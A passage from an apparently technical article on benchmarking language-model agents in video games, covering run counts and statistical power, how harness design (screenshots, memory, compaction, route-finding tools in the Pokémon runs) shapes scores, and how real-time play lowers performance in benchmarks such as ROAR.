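The third row comes from Cheng and colleagues. Their agent won three of ten games without the guides and six of ten with them. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.37, and they call the result directional but not statistically decisive. Even if the true win rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment this size would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference.

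As a rough guide, ten runs per model can reliably detect a difference of about 1.25 standard deviations, and 100 runs a difference of about 0.4. For win rates near 50%, those differences are about 60 and 20 percentage points. Three runs are enough to tell a model that usually succeeds from one that can't play at all, but not to rank models that play well.

The formula relies on uncertain inputs. A standard deviation from three runs is a rough estimate, and the true value could be half as large or several times larger. The observed difference may also be too large, because researchers tend to notice differences that chance has exaggerated. If the true gap between Gemini and GPT-5 in Slay the Spire were half the observed one, each model would need 67 runs instead of 17.

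Researchers should also choose the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs until one model is significantly ahead, they will eventually find many differences that don't exist. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by using the first ten completed games in each condition.

### Run counts in Orak's appendices

All these calculations require the number of runs in each average. Orak's appendices list 20 runs for Super Mario, five each for Street Fighter III and 2048, four for StarCraft II and three for each of the other games, with three attempts at each Minecraft item.

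The reported number of runs for Street Fighter III, five, can't be right for most of the models. Each cleared stage is worth 10 points, so an average over five runs must be a multiple of 2, but Gemini's average is 13.3. Three runs with scores of 0, 20 and 20 would give this average and the reported standard deviation of 11.5, and most other results in the column also fit three runs. GPT-5's average of 19.5 requires at least 19 runs, and GPT-4o's 29.7 requires at least 29. The small models that Park and colleagues trained on game recordings have averages that fit five runs, such as 12.0 and 42.0.

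The error affects the width of the 95% confidence intervals, which depends on the number of runs. The interval for GPT-4o's average would be ±17.8 with five runs, which matches the appendix, but only ±5.3 with 30. Gemini's interval is ±29 with three runs and would be ±14 with five.

The Minecraft results have a similar problem. DeepSeek-R1 scores 41.7 ± 0.0, which corresponds to ten successes in 24 attempts. Ten successes can't be split evenly across three rounds of eight items, so the spread between rounds must have been above zero. Publishing the score of every run, as Cheng and colleagues do for 298 games, would let readers settle such questions themselves.

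### Getting more information from the same runs

Models can play the same set of seeds, so that each gets the same maps and starting conditions. Researchers then calculate the difference between the models on each seed and average the differences. This is a paired comparison, and the variance of each difference is:

σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two models tend to do well on the same seeds. If it were 0.5 in the Slay the Spire example, each model would need about ten runs on shared seeds instead of 17 separate runs. Sharing seeds helps less when the models' choices soon lead them into different situations, because the seed then has less influence on the result.

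Using a single seed, as Orak does in Slay the Spire, also removes the differences between maps, but the average then covers play on only one map. A shared list of many seeds avoids this.

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty without assuming a bell curve. A program draws a new set of runs at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of those averages form the 95% confidence interval. For a suite of games, it draws separately within each game, so every game keeps its original number of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends this stratified version for benchmarks with only a few runs.

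The bootstrap can't add information that isn't in the runs. Every sample drawn from four wins consists of four wins, so GPT-4o's StarCraft II interval would still have zero width. With three runs, only ten different samples are possible.

Most formulas also assume that runs are independent. Suppose a model plays each of five maps four times. If results on the same map have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 runs carry about as much information as eight independent ones:

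effective runs = 20 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5) = 8

Clustered standard errors account for this by treating each map, rather than each run, as the independent unit. The same issue arises in Epoch AI's card-game test, where a model plays ten times in a row and can carry notes from one playthrough to the next. Ten such series contain 100 playthroughs but only ten independent results. Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters.

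Testing many differences at once raises the chance of a false positive. If two equally good models play 12 games and a researcher tests each game at the 0.05 level, there is a 46% chance of at least one significant difference. Park and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-72B this way and found differences in seven of the 12 games, far more than chance would produce. Their test of the averages across all the games also favoured GPT-4o. Orak's data are therefore good enough to separate strong models from much weaker ones, but not to rank the leading models.

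### More games or more runs?

The standard error of 3.9 for the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 applies to these particular 12 games. A reader who wants to know which model is better at games in general faces a further uncertainty, because another set of 12 games could favour the other model. For G games with n runs each, the variance of the average gap is roughly:

variance = τ²/G + v/(G × n)

Here τ² measures how much the true gap between the models differs from game to game, and v is the variance of the gap between two single runs. More runs reduce only the v term, while more games reduce both terms.

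In Orak, the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 ranges from 75 points in Gemini's favour in StarCraft II to 33 in GPT-5's favour in Stardew Valley. If the 12 games were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of the average gap would be about 7.9. Unlimited runs of the same games would lower it only to 6.9. Doubling the number of games, with the same number of runs in each, would lower it to 5.6. Orak's games are not a random sample, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why more runs can't make up for a small selection of games.

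DiG-bench goes furthest in favouring many games over repeated runs, with 70 games and mostly one run of each per model. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of them. Treating the games as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 60% to 81% for its win rate, which is reasonably informative for single runs. Results for individual games are less informative, because one loss doesn't show whether the model can't solve that game or was unlucky. Battleday and colleagues describe their DiG-bench results as effectively based on a single seed and don't report variation between runs.

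### The average run or the best run

The average shows what to expect from one attempt. The best of k attempts shows what a model can achieve when someone is willing to try repeatedly and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that wins 25% of its runs has a 68% chance of winning at least once in four runs. Battleday and colleagues average repeated runs to compare models, but use the best result to judge whether a game is beatable at all, counting it as beaten if Gemini 3.1 Pro won any run. Each measure suits its purpose, but a best result should be reported with the number of attempts.

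Selection can also affect an ordinary average. Park and colleagues chose Orak's default prompting strategies by how well they worked for GPT-4o. In StarCraft II, each of four strategies played four matches, and they won two, none, two and four. The strategy with four wins became the default, and the main ranking reports the same perfect score for GPT-4o. Even if all four strategies had a true win rate of 50%, at least one would have a 23% chance of winning every match. Playing new matches after choosing the strategy would have removed this advantage.

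Epoch AI did something similar for a time. It ran each model with two different limits on how much history could build up before the model had to continue from a summary, and reported the better score. When both settings are equally good, the better score tends to overstate the model's performance because it was selected partly by luck.

### What researchers do, and what it costs

Cheng and colleagues find that recent studies of language-model agents in games typically report 3 to 25 runs per condition.

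| Test | Runs per model | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Orak, Park and colleagues | 3 to 20 per game, by their account | Up to 1,000 steps in a StarCraft II match |
| *AgenticSTS*, Cheng and colleagues | 10 per condition in the main experiment, 5 in some others | Median of 80 minutes per run |
| *DiG-bench*, Battleday and colleagues | Mostly 1 per game | Limit of $100 or $200, or 12 hours, per game |
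| Card-game test, Epoch AI | 5 series of 10 playthroughs; 10 series in older tests | An experienced person needs 2 to 4 hours per playthrough |

In July 2026, Epoch AI raised the number of series per model from between one and three to at least ten, which made its intervals much narrower. In September, it reduced the number to five in its larger experiments so that it could run more kinds of experiment. With the same spread of scores, the usual 90% interval is about 64% wider with five series than with ten.

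Cost is the main obstacle to larger samples. Battleday and colleagues set a limit of $200 per game for most of the models they paid for by use, so one pass through all 70 games could cost up to $14,000 per model, and three passes up to $42,000. A single evening of play cost $100 in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's playthrough of Portal cost an estimated $571, so 55 playthroughs would cost about $31,000.

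Time can be just as limiting. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 99 seconds per step in StarCraft II, so a match that reached Orak's 1,000-step limit would last more than 27 hours. The 80 runs that Cheng and colleagues would need to test their strategy guides reliably would take roughly 107 hours one after another, although researchers can run games in parallel.

The harness has a large effect on these costs. Cheng and colleagues send the model a new summary of about 5,000 tokens for each strategic decision. They compared this with two publicly available agents that keep adding to a single conversation, so their requests grew from about 9,000 tokens to as many as 500,000 within a run. Those agents used 66 to 90 times as many newly processed tokens for each point scored. A cheaper harness can allow many more runs on the same budget, but it may also change how well the model plays.

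Budget limits can affect scores. Battleday and colleagues count a run that reaches its cost or time limit as a loss, so a slow model can lose a game it might have won with more time. Cheng and colleagues repeat runs in which the harness fails and don't count the failures as losses. This is fair if failures are random, but if they are more likely in longer runs, repeating the failed runs discards more of the good runs than of the bad ones and lowers the average.

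## How much of a score belongs to the harness?

More runs make an average more precise, but the average still describes a model inside one harness. Researchers find out what the harness contributes by changing one part of it and keeping the model and the game the same.

### Text, screenshots or both

Park and colleagues varied the observations that models received in Orak. In five of its games, a screenshot shows everything in the usual text description. Five models that accept images played these games with text alone, with screenshots alone and with both.

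The largest effect was in Stardew Valley. GPT-4o scored 81.4 with text, 0 with screenshots and 41.9 with both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53.6 with text and 0 with screenshots, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.2 and 7.6. All three could make money from crops when the harness provided a text description of the farm, so their main difficulty was reading the screen.

The next table averages each model's scores over the five games, which also include Street Fighter III, Super Mario, Baba Is You and 2048.

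| Model | Text | Screenshots | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.8 | 15.7 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 11.9 | 23.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.2 | 15.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 16.8 | 14.6 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7.9 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

The models' ranking depends on whether they receive text or screenshots. GPT-4o is second with text but fourth with screenshots, behind an open model that scored half as much as GPT-4o with text. The four highest screenshot averages are too close to rank reliably, but GPT-4o clearly led the larger Qwen model with text and does not with screenshots.

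In six other games, the text includes facts that aren't on the current screen, so Park and colleagues tested only two conditions, text alone and text with screenshots. Adding screenshots sometimes helped, as when Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in Pokémon Red rose from 63.9 to 72.2. But extra information can make a model play worse, even when it is correct. GPT-4o's score in Ace Attorney fell from 85.3 to 53.5 with screenshots, and chance is unlikely to explain the drop because the standard deviation was below two points in both conditions.

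### Reflection and planning

Orak's harness can also send two extra prompts before each action, one to reflect on the last move and one to plan, as it does in Super Mario. Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o with neither prompt, with each alone and with both.

| Game | Neither | Reflection | Planning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stardew Valley | 34.5 | 15.6 | 54.9 | 81.4 |
| Minecraft | 0.0 | 50.0 | 13.0 | 50.0 |
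| Ace Attorney | 49.9 | 85.3 | 52.7 | 52.8 |
| Her Story | 64.2 | 61.5 | 59.4 | 62.0 |

Across the games, GPT-4o had its best average rank with both the reflection and planning prompts, at 2.2 compared with 3.3 with neither. But the effect of each prompt depended on the game and on whether the other was also used. In Ace Attorney, adding planning to reflection removed nearly all of the gain from reflection. In Stardew Valley, reflection helped only when combined with planning, although the score with neither prompt is very uncertain (34.5, with a standard deviation of 29.9).

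The small model Llama-3.2-3B didn't benefit reliably. Its average rank was 6.4 with neither prompt, 5.6 with reflection and 6.1 with both. Park and colleagues suggest that longer, more complex prompts can hinder small models. The evidence for this is weak because half of the games couldn't reveal any effect. Llama scored 0 in five games and exactly 20 in Baba Is You under every setup.

These results also affect how to read Orak's main ranking, because every model in it uses the prompts chosen for GPT-4o. In Ace Attorney, GPT-4o gains 35 points from that choice. Another model might have gained more from planning, in which case the ranking would understate its ability.

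### Perception, memory and wording

In *lmgame-Bench*, the perception module replaces the picture with text. For the four grid games, it takes the positions of boxes, walls and tiles from the game's own data, which is privileged state. For Super Mario and Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 model describes the picture. The memory module supplies recent states, recent actions and a short lesson about past mistakes. o3 also writes these lessons, so when a weaker model plays with the full harness, some of the reasoning behind its score comes from o3.

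Without the harness, 60% of runs beat a player that chose moves at random. With the harness, 86.7% did. The gains were statistically significant in every game except Super Mario. Testing the modules separately showed that they help with different problems:

| Modules | Sokoban, o4-mini | Sokoban, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2048, GPT-4o | 2048, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.0 | 70.4 | 120.5 |
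| Memory | 1.3 | 1.0 | 107.0 | 118.0 |
| Perception | 5.3 | 6.0 | 73.3 | 117.4 |
| Both | 5.3 | 4.3 | 106.7 | 117.3 |

In Sokoban, the models needed an accurate description of the board, and memory alone added nothing. In 2048, memory lifted GPT-4o from well below random play, which scores 100.4, to slightly above it. Gemini already played 2048 well and gained nothing from either memory or the board description. The reported 2048 scores appear to be logarithmic, rising by ten each time the in-game score doubles, so memory appears to have multiplied GPT-4o's in-game score by more than ten.

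It is tempting to ask what percentage of a score comes from the harness. Two models' results in Candy Crush, a game about matching sweets, show why there is no single answer:

| Model | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59 | 147 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126 | 484 |

Claude with the harness scores 425 points more than GPT-4o without it. The harness's share of that difference depends on which change comes first. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude first adds 67 points, and the harness then adds 358, or 84% of the difference. If the harness comes first, it adds 88 points, or 21%, and the switch to Claude adds 337. Both calculations are valid. The harness adds about four times as many points for Claude as for GPT-4o, and the extra 270 points can't be credited to the model or the harness alone because they depend on both.

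The wording of the prompt also affects the score. lmgame-Bench found that results from several carefully written prompts could differ by more than one standard deviation. It therefore fixed the layout of the prompt and revised the wording with DSPy, a program that tries out changes, judges them by the game's rewards, and selects the prompt with the best average across all the target models. In the game 2048, this reduced the variation between different starting prompts by 33.8% to 63.5%. Optimising for all the models is fairer than optimising for GPT-4o alone, but the prompt with the best average can still suit some models better than others.

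### When to summarise the history

In long games, the harness often has the model replace its history with a summary, which developers call *compaction*.

Epoch AI compared two compaction settings in EBR-bench, its card-game test. One started compaction at 250,000 tokens and the other at about 90% of the model's maximum, usually 880,000 tokens or more.

| Model | Change in score with the lower setting, in percentage points |
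|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

A change of 13.3 points is nearly three of the game's 21 objectives. The setting affects GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in opposite directions, so switching both models to the other setting changes the gap between them by about 25 points, or more than five objectives. Using the same setting for every model would therefore have favoured some models over others. Epoch AI now uses 250,000 tokens for all models except the Fable series, which runs at the higher setting.

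Google's researchers also found that the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing Pokémon tended to repeat past actions instead of forming new plans once its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens (report quoted in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, 2025). This happened even though the model had excellent results on tests of finding facts in long texts.

Some harnesses let the model keep notes in files that survive compaction. Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, reports that such files improved Fable 5's performance in Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's, but it doesn't give the underlying scores. As in Candy Crush, the same aid apparently helped the stronger model more.

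### Pokémon in 2025

The best-known dispute about harnesses concerns Pokémon, where models, tools and game versions often changed at the same time. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, started the first Pokémon project in 2024. He wanted to see how Claude handled very long tasks, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. The Information reports that Claude 3.0 Sonnet couldn't get the game going and that 3.5 Sonnet did a little better. In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red as Claude Plays Pokémon.

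The harness drew a grid of coordinates over each screenshot, and a navigation tool could walk the character to any reachable point on the screen. Qingze Hu notes in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* that the harness also gave Claude facts from the game's memory. Claude kept a store of notes, which a second copy of the model criticised. Anthropic's *Claude Plays Pokémon* describes the prompt as mostly tips on using the tools and reminders, such as not to trust prior knowledge of the game. By April, Claude had taken about 215,000 actions and had been stuck for weeks.

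Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in response. The game was Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Red. Zhang's own description, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists much more help:

- a grid over the screenshot, and data from the game's memory about the player's position, team and surroundings
- a text map that filled in as Gemini explored
- a Pathfinder, a second copy of Gemini that planned routes by working through a search algorithm in its reasoning
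- another copy that solved puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches
- a critic that reviewed the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggested what to do next, based on its own training and not on an outside guide.

Gemini also had trouble reading the pixelated screen, so the harness read the on-screen text from the game's memory. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* concludes that Gemini didn't need to see the screen at all.

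By April 2025, Gemini had got almost twice as far as Claude with about a third as many actions. Julian Bradshaw argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* that this didn't show which model was better. The two models received different inputs, and Zhang was still changing Gemini's harness during the run. The Pathfinder, which Zhang added on April 14, got Gemini through a maze it had failed to solve. Zhang also told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. Bradshaw thought Claude's route-finding tool was arguably better, but a reader objected that it worked only within the current screen, while Gemini's could plan a route across half the map.

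Gemini finished the game in May 2025. Zhang then started a new run without interventions and asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

Giving models the same harness made the comparison between them more informative. *Research Notes* describes such a test with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red. All three saw the game poorly. According to Bradshaw, the differences between them were fairly subtle, and without a refined harness the models struggled even to leave the first room.

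In late 2025, Zhang ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro side by side on Pokémon Crystal in the same harness. The newer model won all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while the older one won four, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. This is much better evidence of progress between models than the race between Claude and Gemini, although each model had only one run.

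### Pokémon in 2026

Claude took another year to finish Pokémon Red. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* follows three versions of the model. Opus 4.5 spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building because it ignored a key on the floor, and 112,000 steps in a mansion full of switches. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles, in about 30,000 steps, but was stuck there for months because it couldn't solve the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.7 solved them and finished the game in May 2026.

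Hershey had changed the harness in the meantime. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on part of the screen, store screenshots for later and send more button presses in one step. Hershey had removed other help, including the critic, some hints about the graphics and much of the general advice.

The zoom tool seemed designed for Victory Road, where Opus 4.6 had failed to find the switches, but Opus 4.7 could see them without zooming in. One viewer doubted that sight had been the problem, saying that Opus 4.6 often noticed the odd tile but dismissed it as decoration. Running Opus 4.6 in the new harness would have helped separate the model's effect from the tools' effect. Readers asked whether anyone had tried such a run, but nobody could point to one.

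Meanwhile, Zhang had been removing aids from Gemini's harness. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without the text map, the Pathfinder, the boulder solver or a prepared list of walkable tiles. It could still write its own route-finding programs in Python.

In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". It says the model received raw screenshots and no maps, navigation aids or extra game information, and that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools. This is strong evidence that the new model needed far less help, but Anthropic published no code, step count, cost or number of attempts.

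Hu tried to reproduce the result in July with a harness of about 800 lines. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the older history. The game kept running while the model thought. The prompt contained general advice, such as trying a different approach after several failures, and an instruction not to rely on remembered knowledge of Pokémon. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

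Hu had tuned even this short prompt. In an earlier test, a small model wrote in its notes that all movement directions failed, then relied on that note over the screen for more than 1,800 turns. Hu then added a warning that notes are past guesses and may be wrong. In August, Hu removed more of the advice, including the recommended number of button presses, for a 2,000-turn run of Pokémon Sapphire. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reports that the model progressed faster than in FireRed. The game had also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the shorter prompt.

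Hu concludes that finishing FireRed now depends on budget rather than ability, and estimates the cost in the low thousands of dollars. The first badge is weak evidence for this, because Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also got through the early game and then both failed in Victory Road. Anthropic's announcement remains the main evidence that Fable 5 can finish FireRed from screenshots alone.

In September 2026, a decision model called Jev, which isn't a language model, finished Pokémon Red in less than a week, according to *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026). Jev picked each move from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it when it reached a dead end.

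Jev's success shows that finishing a game proves little without a description of the harness. A person or program has to prepare a list of choices, and a good list makes the game much easier because the player no longer has to read the screen or work out what is possible. Readers of Bradshaw's article also pointed to PokeBotBad, a purpose-built program that finished the game in 1 hour and 48 minutes in 2017.

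| Player and game | Information about the game | Route-finding | Advice and other help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Grid, facts from memory | Tool for points on the screen | Tips on tools, critic | Unfinished |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Grid, facts from memory, text map | Second copy of Gemini | Critic, boulder solver, some help from Zhang | Finished, May 2025 |
| Gemini, Blue, weaker harness | No text map or list of walkable tiles | Programs it wrote itself | Not given | Finished, about March 2026 |
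| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Walkable tiles highlighted | Not given | Zoom, stored screenshots | Finished, May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, Anthropic's run | Screenshots only | None | Not published | Finished, announced June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, Hu's run | Screenshots and its own notes | None | General advice | First badge, July 2026 |
| Jev, Red | List of choices | Not given | Coaching by Claude Opus 5 | Finished, September 2026 |

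### A fixed harness or a tuned one?

Some researchers want every model to play in the same simple harness. Bradshaw argues that a test that gives too much help measures the harness more than the model, and that Pokémon is a good benchmark only if models can manage mostly on their own. Hu adds that each aid makes up for a specific weakness. If the harness reads coordinates from the game's memory, for example, the test doesn't show whether the model can tell a wall from a path.

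Others tune the harness to get the best play they can. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* explains that Zhang provided the text map because people build a mental map as they play, and language models couldn't yet do so on their own. Zhang wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools, which is also what a game studio needs to know.

Testing models in a fixed harness shows which one plays better under stated conditions, while tuning a harness for a particular model shows what that model can achieve with suitable support. Success in a tuned harness proves that the combination works, but failure is weak evidence against the model, because it might have succeeded in a better harness. Comparing two models in separately tuned harnesses is fair only if similar effort went into tuning each one, and developers rarely measure that effort.

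A simple harness can leave most models at zero. In lmgame-Bench's version of Sokoban, seven of the ten models that could play from images alone scored zero without the benchmark's harness. With the harness on, only four of those ten scored zero, and the other six scored between 1.7 and 8.0. A fixed setting can also favour one model, as the compaction results show.

An outside audit of EBR-bench by Generality Labs led to a similar disagreement. The auditors thought the harness kept models from showing how well they could learn. They suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it regards coping with compaction and keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure.

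The auditors also wanted all models to use the same compaction method. Epoch AI found the suggestion compelling but kept each provider's own method, since customers would normally use it. Testing models under "the same conditions" can therefore mean using identical software for all of them or using the software that normally comes with each one.

Researchers can answer both questions by testing every model in a simple harness and in a richer one, as lmgame-Bench does. Orak's leaderboard separates the two questions by letting participants submit either a new model that plays with the default prompts or a new prompting strategy. Researchers can also run random play in the same harness to measure the score it gives without any skill from the model. For a game as long as Pokémon Red, such comparisons take a long time. Bradshaw estimated in 2025 that a rigorous test would need at least ten full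 playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time newer models would be available.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can tell which question a result answers only if the report describes the harness in detail. The report should list everything the model received at each step, including privileged state, publish the full prompts, and describe the tools, the memory and the compaction setting. If another model wrote reflections, planned routes or gave advice, the report should name that model and explain what it did. For a tuned harness, it should also say which model the developers used for tuning and whether they changed anything or gave hints during the run.

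The report should also define a step. In Hu's FireRed run, 85% of Fable 5's replies contained several button presses, with an average of 3.3 presses per reply. In less formal runs with the same harness, Opus 4.8 never sent more than three presses per reply, and a small Qwen model pressed a single button 60% of the time. A model that sends longer sequences can finish in fewer steps without playing any better. For the same reason, the step counts of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 aren't directly comparable.

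Finally, readers need the cost and the number of attempts, including failed ones. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether Fable 5 usually finishes FireRed or has done so only once.

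## What changes when the game does not wait?

The harness also controls whether the game pauses while the model responds. Park and colleagues pause three of Orak's 12 games (Street Fighter III, Super Mario and StarCraft II) this way, and many other benchmarks pause their games too. Pausing lets researchers study perception and planning in models that are too slow to play at normal speed. It also makes results easier to repeat, because delays from a busy server can't make a model lose.

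Without a pause, a slow reply arrives late:

frames late = frames per second × reply time = 60 × 20 = 1,200

A game running at 60 frames a second advances 1,200 frames while an agent takes 20 seconds to reply. A person reacts to a simple signal in about a quarter of a second, or 15 frames. A slow agent also gets fewer moves, since five minutes of play allow only 15 replies of 20 seconds each.

Even a short delay can make a good move bad. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of Snake in which turning left was safe when the model received its observation. The model took 824 milliseconds to reply, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds, so it moved once more before the turn took effect. The turn then led into a deadly obstacle.

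Pausing removes these problems. It also removes a judgement that human players make constantly, which is when to stop thinking and act.

### StarCraft II in real time

Park and colleagues tested three models on StarCraft II with and without the pause, at the original "Hard" setting and at an easier one. The table gives the percentage of matches won.

| Model | Mean time per step | Hard, paused | Hard, real time | Easy, paused | Easy, real time |
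|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 s | 75 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 s | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 s | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At the original difficulty, models that won most or all of their paused matches won none in real time. At the easy level, only GPT-4o kept its perfect score.

Speed alone doesn't explain this result. In a ten-minute match, Gemini would have time for about six decisions, GPT-4o for 22 and GPT-4o mini for 31. That makes Gemini's failure unsurprising, but GPT-4o mini lost despite being the fastest. It was also the only one of the three to lose paused matches at the hard level, so its decisions may have been too weak to make up for the delay.

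Park and colleagues don't say how many matches this test included. They report a standard deviation of zero for every result, even the 75% win rate, although a mix of wins and losses always has some spread. The total failure at the hard level is striking, but the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini could be based on very few matches.

The harness also added to the delay because it sent reflection and planning prompts each time before the agent chose commands. Park and colleagues had selected this routine with the game paused. A single prompt would get a faster reply and might work better in real time.

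In an earlier comparison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified slow replies as a major problem in VideoGameBench and added VideoGameBench Lite, which pauses until the model answers. With the pause, the best completion score rose only from 0.48% to 1.6%, so the models of the time made little progress even with unlimited time to think.

By late 2026, models were good enough that pausing the game while they replied made a much larger difference. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on GameWorld's 170 tasks using VISTA, a harness that carries out at most one action per reply. The model succeeded in 84.1% of tasks when the game paused for its replies and 42.9% when the game kept running.

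### ROAR: shooters that keep moving

*ROAR*, from October 2026, tests models in a three-dimensional shooting game with up to four players. In the cooperative level, four agents collect coins while gun turrets fire at them. In the competitive level, four agents fight until one is left, and a spreading toxic zone forces them together. In a third level, two teams of two compete, and in a fourth, a single agent does the coin-collecting task. Each game lasts at most five minutes.

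The software runs the game and each agent separately. Each agent takes the newest observation, chooses an action and places it in a buffer, which the game checks at every step. In real-time play, the game takes a step every 250 or 40 milliseconds, using any action in the buffer for that step and then clearing it. If the buffer is empty, the character does nothing. In the turn-based version, the game waits at every step until all the agents have submitted an action.

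The researchers tested five models with extended thinking switched off. They ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, and the small models Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-4 E4B on their own hardware. Each model received screenshots and text. Each cooperative score below is the average of 20 runs, and the competitive scores come from a tournament of 100 matches. All scores run from 0 to 1.

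| Model | Median reply time | Cooperative, waiting | Cooperative, 250 ms | Cooperative, 40 ms | Competitive, waiting | Competitive, 250 ms | Competitive, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 s | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
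| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.10 s | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.06 s | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Gemini lost most of its cooperative score as soon as the game stopped waiting. At the 40-millisecond setting, the share of its shots that hit a target fell from 82% to 23% across the levels, and turrets hit it after 89% of their lock-ons, up from 31%. Gemini often acted too late, firing after the target had moved or dodging after the turret's shot had landed.

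The weakest models scored slightly higher in real-time competition, but this doesn't mean they played better. A player who defeats nobody can still earn up to 0.25 points for survival:

score = 0.75 × (opponents defeated / 3) + 0.25 × (survival time / match length)

Gemma hit almost nothing in any setting. Its score rose from 0.07 to 0.11 because its stronger opponents had become worse at shooting it, so it survived for about 44% of the match instead of 28%.

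In a separate experiment, the researchers added delays to one model, Qwen-3.5 27B, with the game stepping every 250 milliseconds. Its average score was 0.33 with no added delay, 0.29 with a delay of 250 milliseconds, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three seconds. The model and its hardware stayed the same, so the drop is direct evidence that delay lowers the score.

ROAR makes the effect larger because its character stands still whenever the model has not supplied an action, whereas a person would hold down a key to keep moving. Gemini's median reply time is 3.24 seconds, so it acts on about one step in 13 at the 250-millisecond setting and one in 81 at 40 milliseconds. Pan and colleagues instead keep the last command active until the model replies, which keeps Mario from standing still but can make him run into an enemy.

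Aids that improve decisions can lose their value when the game does not wait, because they take time. A harness with memory and several rounds of reasoning raised Gemini's median reply time to 5.9 seconds. With the harness, Gemini played better when the game waited but worse at the 40-millisecond setting. Adding depth and sound information raised its average score on the two coin-collecting levels from 0.86 to 0.90 when the game waited, but made no difference at the 250-millisecond setting.

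These results apply to fast games. Adding the same real-time rules to a building game lowered Gemini's success rate from 45% to 40%, and adding them to a cooking game left it at 55%. In ROAR's cooperative level, the rate fell from 70% to 5%.

### Fast replies are not enough

The model that scores best when the game waits can be a poor choice in real time. In ROAR's cooperative level, Gemini scored 0.78 when the game waited, while Qwen-3.5 27B, which replies in about 0.2 seconds, scored 0.21. In real time at 40 milliseconds, Gemini's score fell to 0.04 and Qwen's to 0.11.

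Pan and colleagues found a similar reversal in 60 test tasks, ten from each of six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds to reply, and Jev, the decision model that finished Pokémon Red, took about half a second. When the game paused for each reply, Sol played better in five of the six types. In real time, Sol averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

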